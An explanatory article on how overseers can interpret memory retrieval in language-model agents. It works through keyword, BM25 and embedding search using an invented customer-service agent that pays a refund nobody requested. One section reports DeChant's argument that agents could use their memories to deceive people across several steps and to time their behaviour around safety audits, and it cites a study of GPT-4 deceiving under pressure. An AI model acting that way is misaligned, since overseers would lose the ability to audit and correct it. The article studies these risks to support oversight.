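# Interpretability of memory retrieval in language-model agents

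## How agents store and retrieve memories

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions such as looking up an order or sending a payment. Many agents keep memories, which are facts, lessons or records of events from earlier work, in a memory store made up of files or a database outside the model's weights. Before the agent acts, software selects some of these memories and adds them to the model's input. An overseer is a user, developer, auditor or regulator who must judge what the agent did. Memory retrieval is interpretable to the extent that an overseer can find out why the software selected a given memory, whether that memory changed the agent's actions, and where it came from.

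Agents need a memory store because the model works only from its context, the text it reads when it produces its next output. Du (2026) notes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that a single context window is often far too small to hold what has happened and what the agent should not repeat. A store also changes what an overseer has to examine. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough to show that it behaved well. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents* that these checks are no longer enough once records persist, because an old record can influence or even authorise a new action. One of their examples is a customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions and operators. They also warn that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it retrieves more strongly.

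*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents for a model to read, and from long-context modelling, which lets the model read more at once. Memory adds decisions about what to store, when to revise it and how to delete it. The paper also distinguishes external stores from memory held in a model's weights or internal activations. People can inspect, correct and delete an external record, whereas a fact in the weights is hard to trace or cleanly remove. An external store gives an overseer a distinct retrieval step to examine.

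### One retrieval step

Take an invented customer-service agent whose store holds five memories:

- M1: "Refund for late parcel customer gave five stars"
- M2: "Refunds above 50 euros need a supervisor"
- M3: "Customer prefers email"
- M4: "Carrier reports delays in the north this week"
- M5: "Paying back a slow delivery earned top marks"

A customer asks where a late parcel is. The agent answers the question and also issues a refund, which nobody requested.

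Tracing a memory starts with how it was written. Suppose M1 began as a long conversation that a model condensed to one line after the case closed. The line omits who approved the refund, and whether the customer gave five stars for the money or for the apology that came with it. Han and colleagues regard this as the structural weakness of text memory, because later retrieval may recover a plausible summary instead of the evidence needed to check it.

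When the customer's message arrives, the system needs a query to search its memories. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, distinguish memories that the host program inserts on its own schedule from memories that the agent requests through a tool. They tested both kinds of system on software-repair tasks. Mem0 searches with the text of the task and keeps the results in the model's instructions for the whole episode. With MemGovern, the agent decides when to search, sees previews of the ten best matches and can then open a record in full. This difference affects any explanation of the refund. If the host searched with the customer's own words, those words explain the matches. If the model wrote the query "compensation for late parcel", the query already pointed towards a refund before any memory arrived, and M1 was retrieved partly for that reason.

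Software then scores each memory against the query. Keyword lookup scores a memory by the words or fields it shares with the query. Nearest-neighbour search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, ranking by embedding similarity is the most widely used baseline, but many systems add other signals. Generative Agents, an influential early design, combines relevance with how recent a memory is and how important a language model rated it. MemRL filters memories by similarity, then re-ranks them by a learned estimate of how much each contributes to success. Such a system could rank M1 and M5 highest because refunds had pleased customers before, and an overseer told only that they were "relevant" would not learn that reason.

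The system then selects which memories to return. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) examines the most common convention, top-k retrieval, in which the system returns a fixed number, k, of the highest-scoring memories for every query. A query with only one good match still returns k memories. Suppose that k is three and that the refund agent receives M1, M4 and M5, but not M2, the supervisor rule. If the parcel cost more than 50 euros, the agent paid the refund without having read the rule against it. A full account of the retrieval therefore has to include the memories that the system left out.

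The simplest systems then paste the selected memories into the prompt. The text the model reads can differ from the stored record, because the system may deliver only a preview or a length limit may cut the record short. If a limit had cut M1 off after "Refund for late parcel", the five stars could not have influenced the model. Xu and colleagues therefore record the exact text that reached the model and judge each memory on that text alone.

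Finally the model produces an output. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) writes the whole step as

$$y_t \sim f_\theta\big(\phi(o_t, s_t) \oplus \psi(M_t; q_t)\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ (the customer's message), $s_t$ is any other state it carries, $M_t$ is the memory store and $q_t$ is the query. The function $\psi$ performs the retrieval, $\phi$ prepares the rest of the input, and $\oplus$ joins the two, usually by putting one text after the other. The model $f$, with weights $\theta$, generates the output $y_t$. Memory enters only through $\psi$, and $\theta$ does not change. An overseer can therefore log the retrieved text, remove a memory and run the model again. But $f$ processes the customer's message and all three memories together, and its output does not show which of them mattered.

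### Four questions about a retrieved memory

An overseer who looks into the refund can ask why the system retrieved M1. The answer is a match explanation, such as that M1 shares the words "late parcel" with the request or that its embedding is close to the query's. A match explanation doesn't show whether M1 affected the payment. The difference a retrieved memory made to the output is called its influence, and testing it requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done without M1.

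Agents often retrieve relevant memories without using them. Xu and colleagues had a language model judge the recorded memory deliveries in 8,000 runs of a coding agent. Between 51% and 80% of the relevant memories went unused, depending on the memory system. A memory counted as unused if the agent did not act on it, open a fuller version or mention it. These figures depend on the model's reading of transcripts, which the study did not confirm with reruns. In the hardest tasks of a smaller evaluation, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct value was among the retrieved memories in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. An overseer who assumes that every retrieved memory influenced the agent's behavior will therefore often be wrong.

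A memory's provenance is the record of the events it derives from, including who did what and when. M1's provenance would include the original conversation and whatever program summarised it. If the original customer had asked for the refund and a supervisor had approved it, M1 would not justify refunding a customer who only wanted to know where a parcel was. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, insist on distinguishing what influenced an action from what supports it, and point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

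An overseer may see less than the system records. For example, the support manager's screen may show only "used 3 memories" even though the system has stored the query, the scores and the source conversation. Wang and colleagues propose that a retrieval trace include the query or context that triggered it, the memories and their original sources, the relevance signals, whether each memory is still valid, and links to the tool calls and answers that followed.

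These items deserve different degrees of trust, and Wang and colleagues classify them by origin. The software can log that M1 entered the context. Someone has to infer from reruns or the transcript that M1 led to the refund. If the agent states that it relied on M4, the link is a declaration. Wang and colleagues rank declarations as the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. Showing logged, inferred and declared links in the same typeface may lead readers to trust them equally.

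### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the manager asks the agent why it issued the refund, and the agent replies, "The carrier reported delays in the north, so I compensated the customer." This explanation may be false, even though it sounds plausible and cites a real memory. The agent might have issued the refund without M4, and might have withheld it without M1 and M5, which both associate refunds with high ratings.

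Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard terms for this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. It can have either property without the other. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this situation. The stakes are lower in the refund case, but the problem is the same, because a manager who believes the answer about M4 will check the carrier's reports and leave M1 and M5 in place.

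They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot test its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also argue that a method's faithfulness must be verified even if its design looks transparent. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. In their example, an imagined system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would learn when to distrust the model, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how it reached its answers. A more promising test is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation names and check whether the decision changes.

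Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation method to be perfectly faithful and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness, such as whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or type of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this measurement an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the proxies they use give different results across tasks and models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes the explanations that language models give of themselves as "plausible by default" and conjectures that training on human preferences may work against faithful ones.

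How an agent retrieves a memory is usually easier to explain faithfully than how the model uses it. A program computes the retrieval scores, and a developer who has kept the query, the memory store and the code can often rerun the search. But a faithful explanation of why a memory matched misleads anyone who reads it as an explanation of the agent's action. For example, "M4 scored highest because it concerns delivery delays" might describe the search correctly without explaining the payment.

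### DeChant's argument about memory and safety

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) asks whether agents should have such memories at all. Episodic memory is memory of particular events the agent took part in, such as the case behind M1, as opposed to general facts such as M2. DeChant thinks it can help people oversee agents. As agents work for longer and with less human supervision, people can't watch everything they do and will have to rely on the agents' own records. Explaining why an agent did something also requires an accurate record of what it did.

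An agent could also use the same records to deceive people. Unlike a flat denial, a deception with several stages requires memory, because the agent has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people about it. DeChant adds that an agent could use its records to learn when safety audits usually happen and what they contain, and so evade them. His evidence for the deception claim is an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, under pressure to commit an illegal act in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a scratchpad holds reasoning within a single episode, and the result could reflect the extra reasoning more than anything the model remembered. DeChant concedes that many of the risks had not yet appeared in deployed systems.

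A more modest worry of his fits the refund agent better. He imagines a household robot that watches its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's flat. Later, when asked to bake, the robot lets itself into the flat because it missed that the owner had first got permission. M1 has the same gap, since it records the refund and the reward but not the circumstances that made the refund appropriate.

DeChant proposes four principles: people should be able to interpret an agent's memories; users should be able to add and delete them; the memories should be stored in a format users can detach from the rest of the system; and the agent should not be able to edit them.

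Detachability depends on where the memories are stored, not on whether retrieval is interpretable. It makes the tests for influence possible, since an overseer can remove a memory only if it can be separated cleanly from the agent. The ban on editing doesn't require interpretable retrieval either, because it depends on permissions. DeChant wants the ban so that an agent cannot improve its reported performance by altering the record, though he admits that it conflicts with making memories easy for users to edit. Among the systems that Xu and colleagues tested, MemGovern uses a fixed collection that no run can change, while Mem0 lets the agent save memories during a task.

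The principle of interpretable memories depends partly on retrieval. All five memories in the example are plain sentences, but reading them does not show which ones the model received on the day of the refund. DeChant also wants people to be able to search the memories in ordinary language, for instance to ask whether an agent has ever done a certain thing. If the manager searches for unrequested refunds and finds none, the result is reassuring only if the manager can tell whether no such memories exist or the search missed them.

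User control depends on it most. A manager who wants to stop the unrequested refunds has to know which memories to delete. M1 is easy to identify because its text contains "refund" and "late parcel". M5 records the same lesson in other words, so if the manager deletes only M1, the next customer with a late parcel may still get a refund.

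## Keyword and rule-based lookup

Keyword lookup gives short explanations for its matches, for example, that memory M1 contains "late" and "parcel". These explanations are faithful because they restate the computation that produced the result, but they don't cover who chose the search words or which other memories make the same point in different words.

### Patterns, Boolean queries and filters

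The simplest tool is grep, a command-line program that prints every line of a file that contains a given string or matches a given pattern. If the manager searches the five memories for "late parcel", grep returns M1. The pattern `late|delay`, in which the bar means "or", returns M1 and M4, because "delays" contains "delay". Grep compares characters, not words, so "late" would also match a memory about a broken plate. A search for "refund" would miss M1 and M2, which begin with a capital R, unless the manager set grep to ignore case. When a result is unwelcome, anyone can find the cause by comparing the memory with the pattern.

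A Boolean query combines words with AND, OR and NOT. The query `(late OR slow) AND (parcel OR delivery)` returns M1 and M5 and excludes M4 because M4 contains none of the four words. Search engines answer such queries using an inverted index, a table that lists the memories containing each word.

Filters work on fields stored alongside the text, such as a date or an author. The reason for a match is equally definite, but only as reliable as the field. A program wrote M1 after the case closed, so M1's date field might hold the date of the case or of the summary, and its author field might name the program or the human operator. A filter for memories written by staff could keep or drop M1 depending on whom the author field names. If a language model filled in the field, for instance by tagging M2 as "policy", the filter treats the model's judgement as a recorded fact.

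### BM25 and a worked score

A Boolean query or a filter settles which memories qualify but doesn't put them in order. The usual formula for ranking them is BM25, which dates from 1994 and adds up one contribution for each word in the query:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,m)=\sum_{w\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-\mathrm{df}_w+0.5}{\mathrm{df}_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\mathrm{tf}_{w,m}}{\mathrm{tf}_{w,m}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|m|/L\right)}$$

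Here $q$ is the query, $m$ a memory and $w$ a word in the query. $N$ is the number of memories in the store, and $\mathrm{df}_w$ is the number that contain $w$. $\mathrm{tf}_{w,m}$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $m$, $|m|$ is the length of $m$ in words, and $L$ is the average length of a memory.

The logarithm, called the inverse document frequency or idf, gives more weight to words that few memories contain. The fraction after it grows with each repetition of a word but levels off, never exceeding 2.2 when $k_1 = 1.2$. The constant $b$ sets how strongly the formula discounts long memories, from not at all at 0 to fully in proportion to their length at 1. Theory doesn't fix either constant, so developers tune them by experiment or accept the defaults. Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity*, the documentation of an open-source search library, gives defaults of $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$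 and the same idf formula.

Suppose the software searches the five memories for "late parcel". Only M1 contains either word. Each word occurs in one memory out of five, so its idf is $\ln(1 + 4.5/1.5) = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. M1 has eight words and the average memory has 6.8, which makes the contribution of each word

$$1.386\times\frac{2.2}{1+1.2\,(0.25+0.75\times 8/6.8)}\approx 1.386\times 0.933\approx 1.29$$

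The total is about 2.59, and the other four memories score zero.

The score splits exactly by word, with half coming from "late" and half from "parcel". Word order doesn't matter, so "parcel late" would score the same. The manager can calculate in advance how deleting a word will change the score. If she drops "late" from the query, M1's score falls to 1.29. If she deletes "late" from M1 instead, the score falls only to 1.35, because M1 is now shorter and "parcel" makes up more of it.

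Some search engines print this arithmetic on request. An example in Elastic's *Explain API* breaks a score of 1.694 into a constant of 2.2 ($k_1+1$), an idf of 1.386 and a factor for how often the word occurs. The part of M1's score that comes from "late" has the same first two numbers and a third factor of 0.424. OpenSearch's *Explain API* also reports why a document does not match. The manager can therefore get a complete answer to why the agent never saw the supervisor rule, which is that M2 contains neither "late" nor "parcel".

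Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a method that looks transparent still needs checking. Here, anyone with the query, the store, the two constants and the rules for splitting text into words can easily do that by recomputing the sum.

### What a score by words leaves unclear

M5 shares no word with "late parcel", so it scores zero whatever the values of $k_1$ and $b$. This explains exactly why M5 is missing from the results, but the explanation helps only a manager who already suspects that M5 exists.

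An exact explanation can also reveal a silly reason for a match. Suppose the software searches with the customer's full sentence, "Where is the late parcel?" In this small store "the" occurs only in M4, so the formula treats it as rare and gives it the same weight as "parcel". M4 scores 1.29 because it contains "the". Many systems remove such common words before searching, but the example shows that a word can be rare in a store and still be irrelevant to the topic.

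The weights also change as the store grows. Suppose the agent saves a sixth memory, "Parcel left with neighbour". Two memories now contain "parcel", so its idf drops from 1.39 to 1.03, while the idf of "late" rises to 1.54. M1's total falls from 2.59 to 2.32, although neither M1 nor the query has changed. In a store of 1,000 memories where only M1 contained "late", the idf of that word would be 6.50. An overseer who reruns an old search on the current store may therefore get different scores and a different ranking. To reproduce the original result, she needs a copy of the store from the time of that search, or at least its word counts.

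In a large system, an index may be divided into pieces called shards, and Elastic notes that its engine counts word frequencies separately in each one. Two memories with identical text can therefore receive different scores if they are in different shards. The engine can report the counts it used, but OpenSearch describes its explanation function as resource-intensive and recommends using it sparingly, for troubleshooting. A developer who expects to need explanations months later would do better to log the counts with each retrieval.

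### When the agent writes the query

In many agents, the model chooses the search words instead of the customer or the manager, and it can use the whole query language. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogicalRAG, a system that works this way. The model writes queries with AND, OR, NOT, brackets and quoted phrases, and it can restrict a term to a document's title or body. An inverted index first finds the documents that satisfy the query. BM25 then ranks those documents and cannot add any others. After reading the results, the model can tighten the query, loosen it or exclude a distracting term, for up to eight rounds.

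One of their examples asks which composer with an Italian libretto was born on 4 March 1678. The model first searches for "born 4 March 1678", requiring every word to appear, and finds Antonio Vivaldi. It then searches for "Antonio Vivaldi operas Italian libretto" with OR as the default and finds a Vivaldi opera with an Italian libretto. A reader can trace nearly every word of the second query to the question or the first result. "Operas" is in neither the question nor the passages quoted from the first search, so the model either read it elsewhere or added it on its own.

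The logic explains more of the selection in the first search than in the second. In the first, a passage had to contain all four terms. In the second, it needed only one of the five words, so BM25 mostly determined which passages were selected. When Zeng and colleagues disabled the operators on 1,200 questions, the share of answers that a judging model accepted fell only from 73.6% to 71.2%.

A failed logical query can be informative. Zeng and colleagues removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets, so that the right response was to decline to answer. LogicalRAG gave unsupported wrong answers to 8.3% of them, compared with 12.8% for an otherwise similar agent whose search also used embeddings. They explain the difference by arguing that repeated empty or poor results from logical queries indicate that the evidence may be missing, whereas embedding search still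 returns something related. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also used Wikipedia passages, which are longer and more carefully worded than an agent's notes to itself.

The approach depends on the model choosing the right search words. With the smallest model tested, LogicalRAG scored three percentage points below the agent that also used embeddings, and with the largest the two were level. The gap did not shrink steadily with model size: it was 0.4 points for the second-smallest model and 2.3 for the next one up. For the refund agent, a capable model might search for `(late OR slow) AND (parcel OR delivery)` and find M5, while a weaker one might search only for "late parcel".

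One objection to logical queries is that they leave the model's choice of query unexplained. If the refund agent writes `refund AND late`, the match with M1 is fully explained, but nothing in the inverted index explains why the model searched for refunds. LogicalRAG has the model write a plan before it searches, but the plan is the model's own declaration, the kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues rank lowest.

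Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Grep All You Need?* that many things can influence a query before the model writes it. They gave agents 116 questions about long stored conversations and a grep tool that ranks results by the number of matches. Their own agent program, Chronos, varies the search hints in its instructions by question type and adds the 15 best results of an embedding search to the context before the agent begins. A word in a later grep pattern may therefore come from one of those results. In commercial command-line agents such as Claude Code, the model also chooses grep's options and which files to search, and the provider's handling of the context is largely hidden from the user.

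Sen and colleagues' results suggest that this surrounding program affects accuracy, but not by how much. With grep, the same model answered 93.1% of the questions correctly in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. In the second experiment, which also used the full conversation histories, Claude Code did better, with 94.0% to Chronos's 89.7%. They acknowledge that their tables do not isolate the query strings or the retrieved results, so readers cannot tell whether different queries caused these differences.

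The objection is right about where the opacity goes, but an overseer can still inspect and test a written query. If the agent had searched for `refunds AND NOT supervisor`, she could see from the log that it had excluded the supervisor rule, even if nobody could establish why. She can also replace the agent's query with the customer's own words and see which memories are no longer retrieved. The search repeats exactly, but the agent may not write the same query again, because Zeng and colleagues ran their model at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some chance in its choice of words.

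A developer could avoid the problem by always using the customer's message as the query. This would make the query easy to explain, but the model could no longer generate search terms such as "slow delivery".

### Scores built from named signals

Other systems score memories on qualities with familiar names, such as usefulness or reliability, and present the names as the explanation. A-MAC, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, uses such a score to decide which memories enter the store at all. A memory that it rejects can never be retrieved, so its rules belong to any full account of why a search found nothing. It rates each candidate memory $m$ from 0 to 1 on utility, confidence, novelty, recency and type, and takes a weighted sum:

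$$S(m)=w_1U(m)+w_2C(m)+w_3N(m)+w_4R(m)+w_5T(m)$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to one. A-MAC admits the memory if $S(m)$ reaches a threshold, which was 0.55 in the tests. The developers searched for the weights and threshold that best reproduced labelled decisions, as measured by F1. F1 combines the share of admitted memories that deserved admission with the share of deserving memories that were admitted. The full system's F1 was 0.583.

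| Signal | How A-MAC computes it | Loss in F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Pattern rules that favour lasting facts, such as preferences, over passing states | 0.107 |
| Novelty | One minus the embedding similarity to the closest stored memory | 0.028 |
| Utility | A language model's rating of future usefulness | 0.023 |
| Confidence | Word-sequence overlap with an earlier turn of the conversation | 0.015 |
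| Recency | A decay formula that halves the value about every 69 hours | 0.013 |

Like a BM25 score, this score is an exact sum of its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that M1 gets 0.9 for utility, 0.3 for confidence, 0.6 for novelty, 0.9 for recency and 0.4 for type. The total is 0.62, so A-MAC adds M1 to the store. If the model had rated its utility at 0.5, the total would have been 0.54 and A-MAC would have rejected it. The overseer can see that the utility rating made the difference, but not why the model rated it 0.9. A-MAC sets the model's temperature to zero, which makes the rating more repeatable but doesn't explain it.

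The other names can also mislead. "Confidence" measures whether a memory resembles something in the conversation, so an accurate copy of a customer's false statement scores well. An overseer can check this score by comparing the two texts, but "novelty" depends on an embedding, which provides no shared words to inspect.

The ablation results suggest that the model call, the least explicable part of A-MAC, contributes little. It takes up 97.6% of the computing time, yet removing it lowers F1 by only 0.023, while removing the type rules lowers it by more than four times as much. A developer could remove the call and have a score that is easier to audit. The F1 figures call for caution, though. Zhang and colleagues also report 0.482 for personal conversations and 0.338 for professional ones, which together make up the same 225 test samples. If the system made the same decisions in both analyses,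 the overall F1 would have to lie between those two values, but it is reported as 0.583.

The link between name and decision is weaker in the Memory Decision Layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, designed it to judge memories after retrieval and decide whether the model should use them or abstain. It takes three signals:

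- Relevance is the highest embedding similarity between the query and any retrieved memory.
- Reliability is the average embedding similarity among the relevant memories, reduced when word rules detect contradictions between them.
- Risk comes from the question's category or from keywords for fields such as health, law and finance.

The controller turns each signal into a list of 16 numbers and projects the lists onto separate sets of directions, which it derives from a random matrix. It then combines the projections and squashes the result with a nonlinear function. The length of the resulting vector gives "confidence", and its angle to the relevance vector gives "consistency". The final score is confidence multiplied by $0.3 + 0.7\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the consistency.

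An overseer can read both numbers but can't break either down into contributions from relevance, reliability and risk, whereas M1's BM25 score breaks down into contributions from each word. Each direction's only meaning is the signal assigned to it, and a different random matrix can change the confidence for the same three inputs. Zhang and colleagues defend the projection as a structure for attribution, though removing it raised the accuracy of the controller's decisions from 61.2% to 64.0%.

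They also present confidence and consistency as separately auditable, although the two correlate at 0.902. Average consistency was 0.950 for correct decisions and 0.946 for incorrect ones. The difference is statistically significant over 3,600 records, but it changes the multiplier only from 0.962 to 0.965, which is too little for an auditor to spot a bad decision.

The paper rates the controller's interpretability as "extremely high" and that of logistic regression on the same signals as "medium", without testing either on people. Logistic regression was more accurate, at 63.3%, and its score is a weighted sum, which does separate into a contribution from each signal. The controller's best result was eliminating false answers to high-risk questions in several tests. The risk signal behind this result is largely a list of categories and keywords, so "the system abstained because this is a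 medical question" may explain an abstention better than either computed number. The paper reports no false-answer rate for a plain rule that abstains on those categories.

In the refund case, the names could mislead the manager. M1 and M5 would probably have similar embeddings, so the controller would count their agreement as reliability, even though they may repeat the same mistaken lesson. The risk signal depends on keywords in the question, and a question about a late parcel contains no medical, legal or financial ones. The controller could therefore label the memories relevant, reliable and low-risk before the agent issued an unrequested refund.

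## Nearest-neighbour search over embeddings

Nearest-neighbour search can retrieve M5, the memory about a slow delivery, for the query "late parcel", although keyword lookup gave it a score of zero. Anyone who has the vectors can recompute the similarity score, as with BM25. But this score does not break down into contributions from individual words, so the overseer cannot tell from it why M5 matched.

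### From text to a score

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a vector with the same number of entries for every text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token that also reflects the tokens around it. It then reduces these to a single vector, for instance by averaging them. The agent's software encodes each memory once, when saving it, and encodes the query when searching.

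Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, used two such encoders. DistilBERT averages its token vectors into one vector of 768 numbers, while the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B uses the last token's vector, which has 2,560. Two of their settings matter for explaining a match. They cut texts off after 350 tokens for DistilBERT and 512 for Qwen3, so later text in a memory could not affect its vector. Qwen3 also has a default instruction that precedes each query, so the query's vector can depend on words that neither the customer nor the agent wrote.

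Developers train an encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and pushes the others apart, which is how "slow delivery" can end up near "late parcel". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{\sum_i q_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

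Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Suppose an encoder produces only three numbers per text and gives "late parcel" the vector (2, 2, 1).

| Memory | Vector | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| M1: "Refund for late parcel customer gave five stars" | (6, 3, 2) | 0.952 |
| M5: "Paying back a slow delivery earned top marks" | (2, 1, 2) | 0.889 |
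| M4: "Carrier reports delays in the north this week" | (2, 3, 6) | 0.762 |
| M2: "Refunds above 50 euros need a supervisor" | (6, −3, 2) | 0.381 |
| M3: "Customer prefers email" | (−3, 2, 6) | 0.190 |

For M5 the numerator is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is 8/9. With k = 3, the agent again receives M1, M5 and M4 but not the supervisor rule.

### Coordinates without names

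M5's score splits exactly into three parts, 0.444, 0.222 and 0.222, one for each coordinate. These parts correspond to positions in a list, not to words as in BM25. The textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains that dense embeddings spread meaning across all their coordinates, which makes individual coordinates uninterpretable.

The split is also arbitrary. If someone rotates all six vectors together so that the query becomes (3, 0, 0), M5 becomes (2.67, 0.33, 1.33). The rotation preserves every length and angle, so every cosine and search result stays the same, but the whole 0.889 now comes from the first coordinate. An explanation such as "coordinate 1 contributed half the score" therefore describes the choice of axes as much as the two texts.

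A high similarity score may not reflect the part of the text that matters. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out that a single vector has to support the entire decision, so the score can be high because two texts are generally related, while missing a specific detail. A message asking where a parcel is and a message demanding money for it might both be embedded near M5, because all three concern slow deliveries.

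The manager can still experiment by replacing "late" with "blue" in the query, encoding it again and seeing how far M5 falls. She could have calculated this effect in advance with BM25, but with embeddings she has to run the encoder, and the result applies only to the replacement she tried.

### Scores without a fixed scale

A manager who sees "similarity 0.889" will want to know whether that is high. The usual training objective gives no answer. For each query, it minimises

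$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum e^{s^{-}/\tau}}$$

where $s^{+}$ is the score of the matching text, each $s^{-}$ is the score of a text that doesn't match, and $\tau$ is a constant. Adding 0.1 to every score for one query multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leaves $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged. Training therefore rewards the gaps between scores for the same query and doesn't anchor their level. A cosine of 0.7 could be the best match for one query and an irrelevant text for another.

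The vectors may also crowd together. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that encoders of this kind tend to place texts in a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts have high cosine similarities. The manager would therefore learn more from seeing M5's score next to the scores of the other memories for the same query, or of a random sample, than from seeing it alone.

Some systems avoid the problem by using ranks. Sen and colleagues describe reciprocal rank fusion as a way to merge keyword and embedding results. It uses each memory's position in the two lists, so it needs no common scale. A different training objective, the sigmoid loss, might also help. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that its optimal solutions are exactly the embeddings in which one cutoff separates relevant from irrelevant texts for all queries. In their tests,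 it separated the two groups by a wider margin than the usual loss, but the vectors had only 6 to 30 numbers.

### Approximate search

Comparing a query with every memory takes time proportional to the number of memories. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the memories that are likely to be close. One common method sorts the vectors into groups beforehand and searches only the groups whose average vectors are nearest the query. Another links each vector to several of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query until no linked vector is closer.

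Both methods can miss a true neighbour. Suppose an index sorts the five memories into two groups, M1 and M2 in one and M3, M4 and M5 in the other. The query's cosine is 0.74 with the first group's average and 0.69 with the second's. If the search opens only the first group, it returns M1 and M2 and misses M5, the second-closest memory in the store. In this case the error causes the search to return the supervisor rule, so the agent might behave better as a result. The cosines between the query and each memory cannot alone explain this result, because the search returned M2 at 0.381 and missed M5 at 0.889.

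Nearest-neighbour search may be followed by further steps. Sen and colleagues' vector tool reranks the retrieved passages using a second score and lets the agent choose how many to receive. The final order depends on the second score, so a reader with a log of only the first scores can see why passages were shortlisted but not why they were ranked in that order.

Developers can measure the error from approximate search by running an exact search on a sample of logged queries and counting the neighbours that the approximate search missed. For many agents, they could avoid this error by using exact search for every query. Comparing a query with 10,000 memories, each stored as 1,024 numbers, takes about ten million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

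### A new encoder or a larger store

Different encoders arrange the same texts differently, so a developer who replaces the encoder has to encode every memory again. The old and new vectors are not comparable and may differ in length.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 encoders on 193 memory-retrieval tasks in *LMEB*. Their main score, from 0 to 100, is higher when relevant memories appear nearer the top of the first ten results. No encoder scored highest on all four types of memory, and larger models were not always better. On memories of past conversations, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 50.97 and the larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 43.58. On tools and past task experience, the larger model scored slightly higher, 59.81 to 59.56. Upgrading the encoder could therefore change which conversations an agent recalls while barely affecting how well it recalls procedures. To explain an old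 match, an overseer needs the encoder used at the time as well as the stored memories.

Adding a sixth memory changed M1's BM25 score in keyword lookup, but it does not change M1's cosine with the query. The new memory can still push M1 out of the top results by scoring higher. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) added about a million web passages to a small collection of scientific texts, and the share of relevant texts that appeared in the first ten results fell by roughly 20%. They attribute the drop to noise in the similarity scores, since adding irrelevant texts makes it more likely that some will outscore a relevant one by chance.

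### The limit that dimension sets

The number of coordinates, or dimension, also restricts which memories a search can return together. In the example with three coordinates, no query at all can return M1, M2 and M4 as its top three. For every possible query vector $q$, the cosines satisfy

$$12\cos(q,M_3)+45\cos(q,M_5)=8\cos(q,M_1)+7\cos(q,M_2)+42\cos(q,M_4)$$

The weights on each side add up to 57. If M1, M2 and M4 all scored above M3 and M5, the right side would be larger than the left, which is impossible. Yet the manager might want exactly this set, which contains the earlier refund, the supervisor rule and the carrier's delays. With a fourth coordinate, the five vectors would not have to satisfy any such equation.

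Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit. Suppose that for every set of $k$ texts out of $n$, some query scores all of its members at least $2\gamma$ above the rest. The queries for two different sets must then lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around these queries do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Since volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius,

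$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

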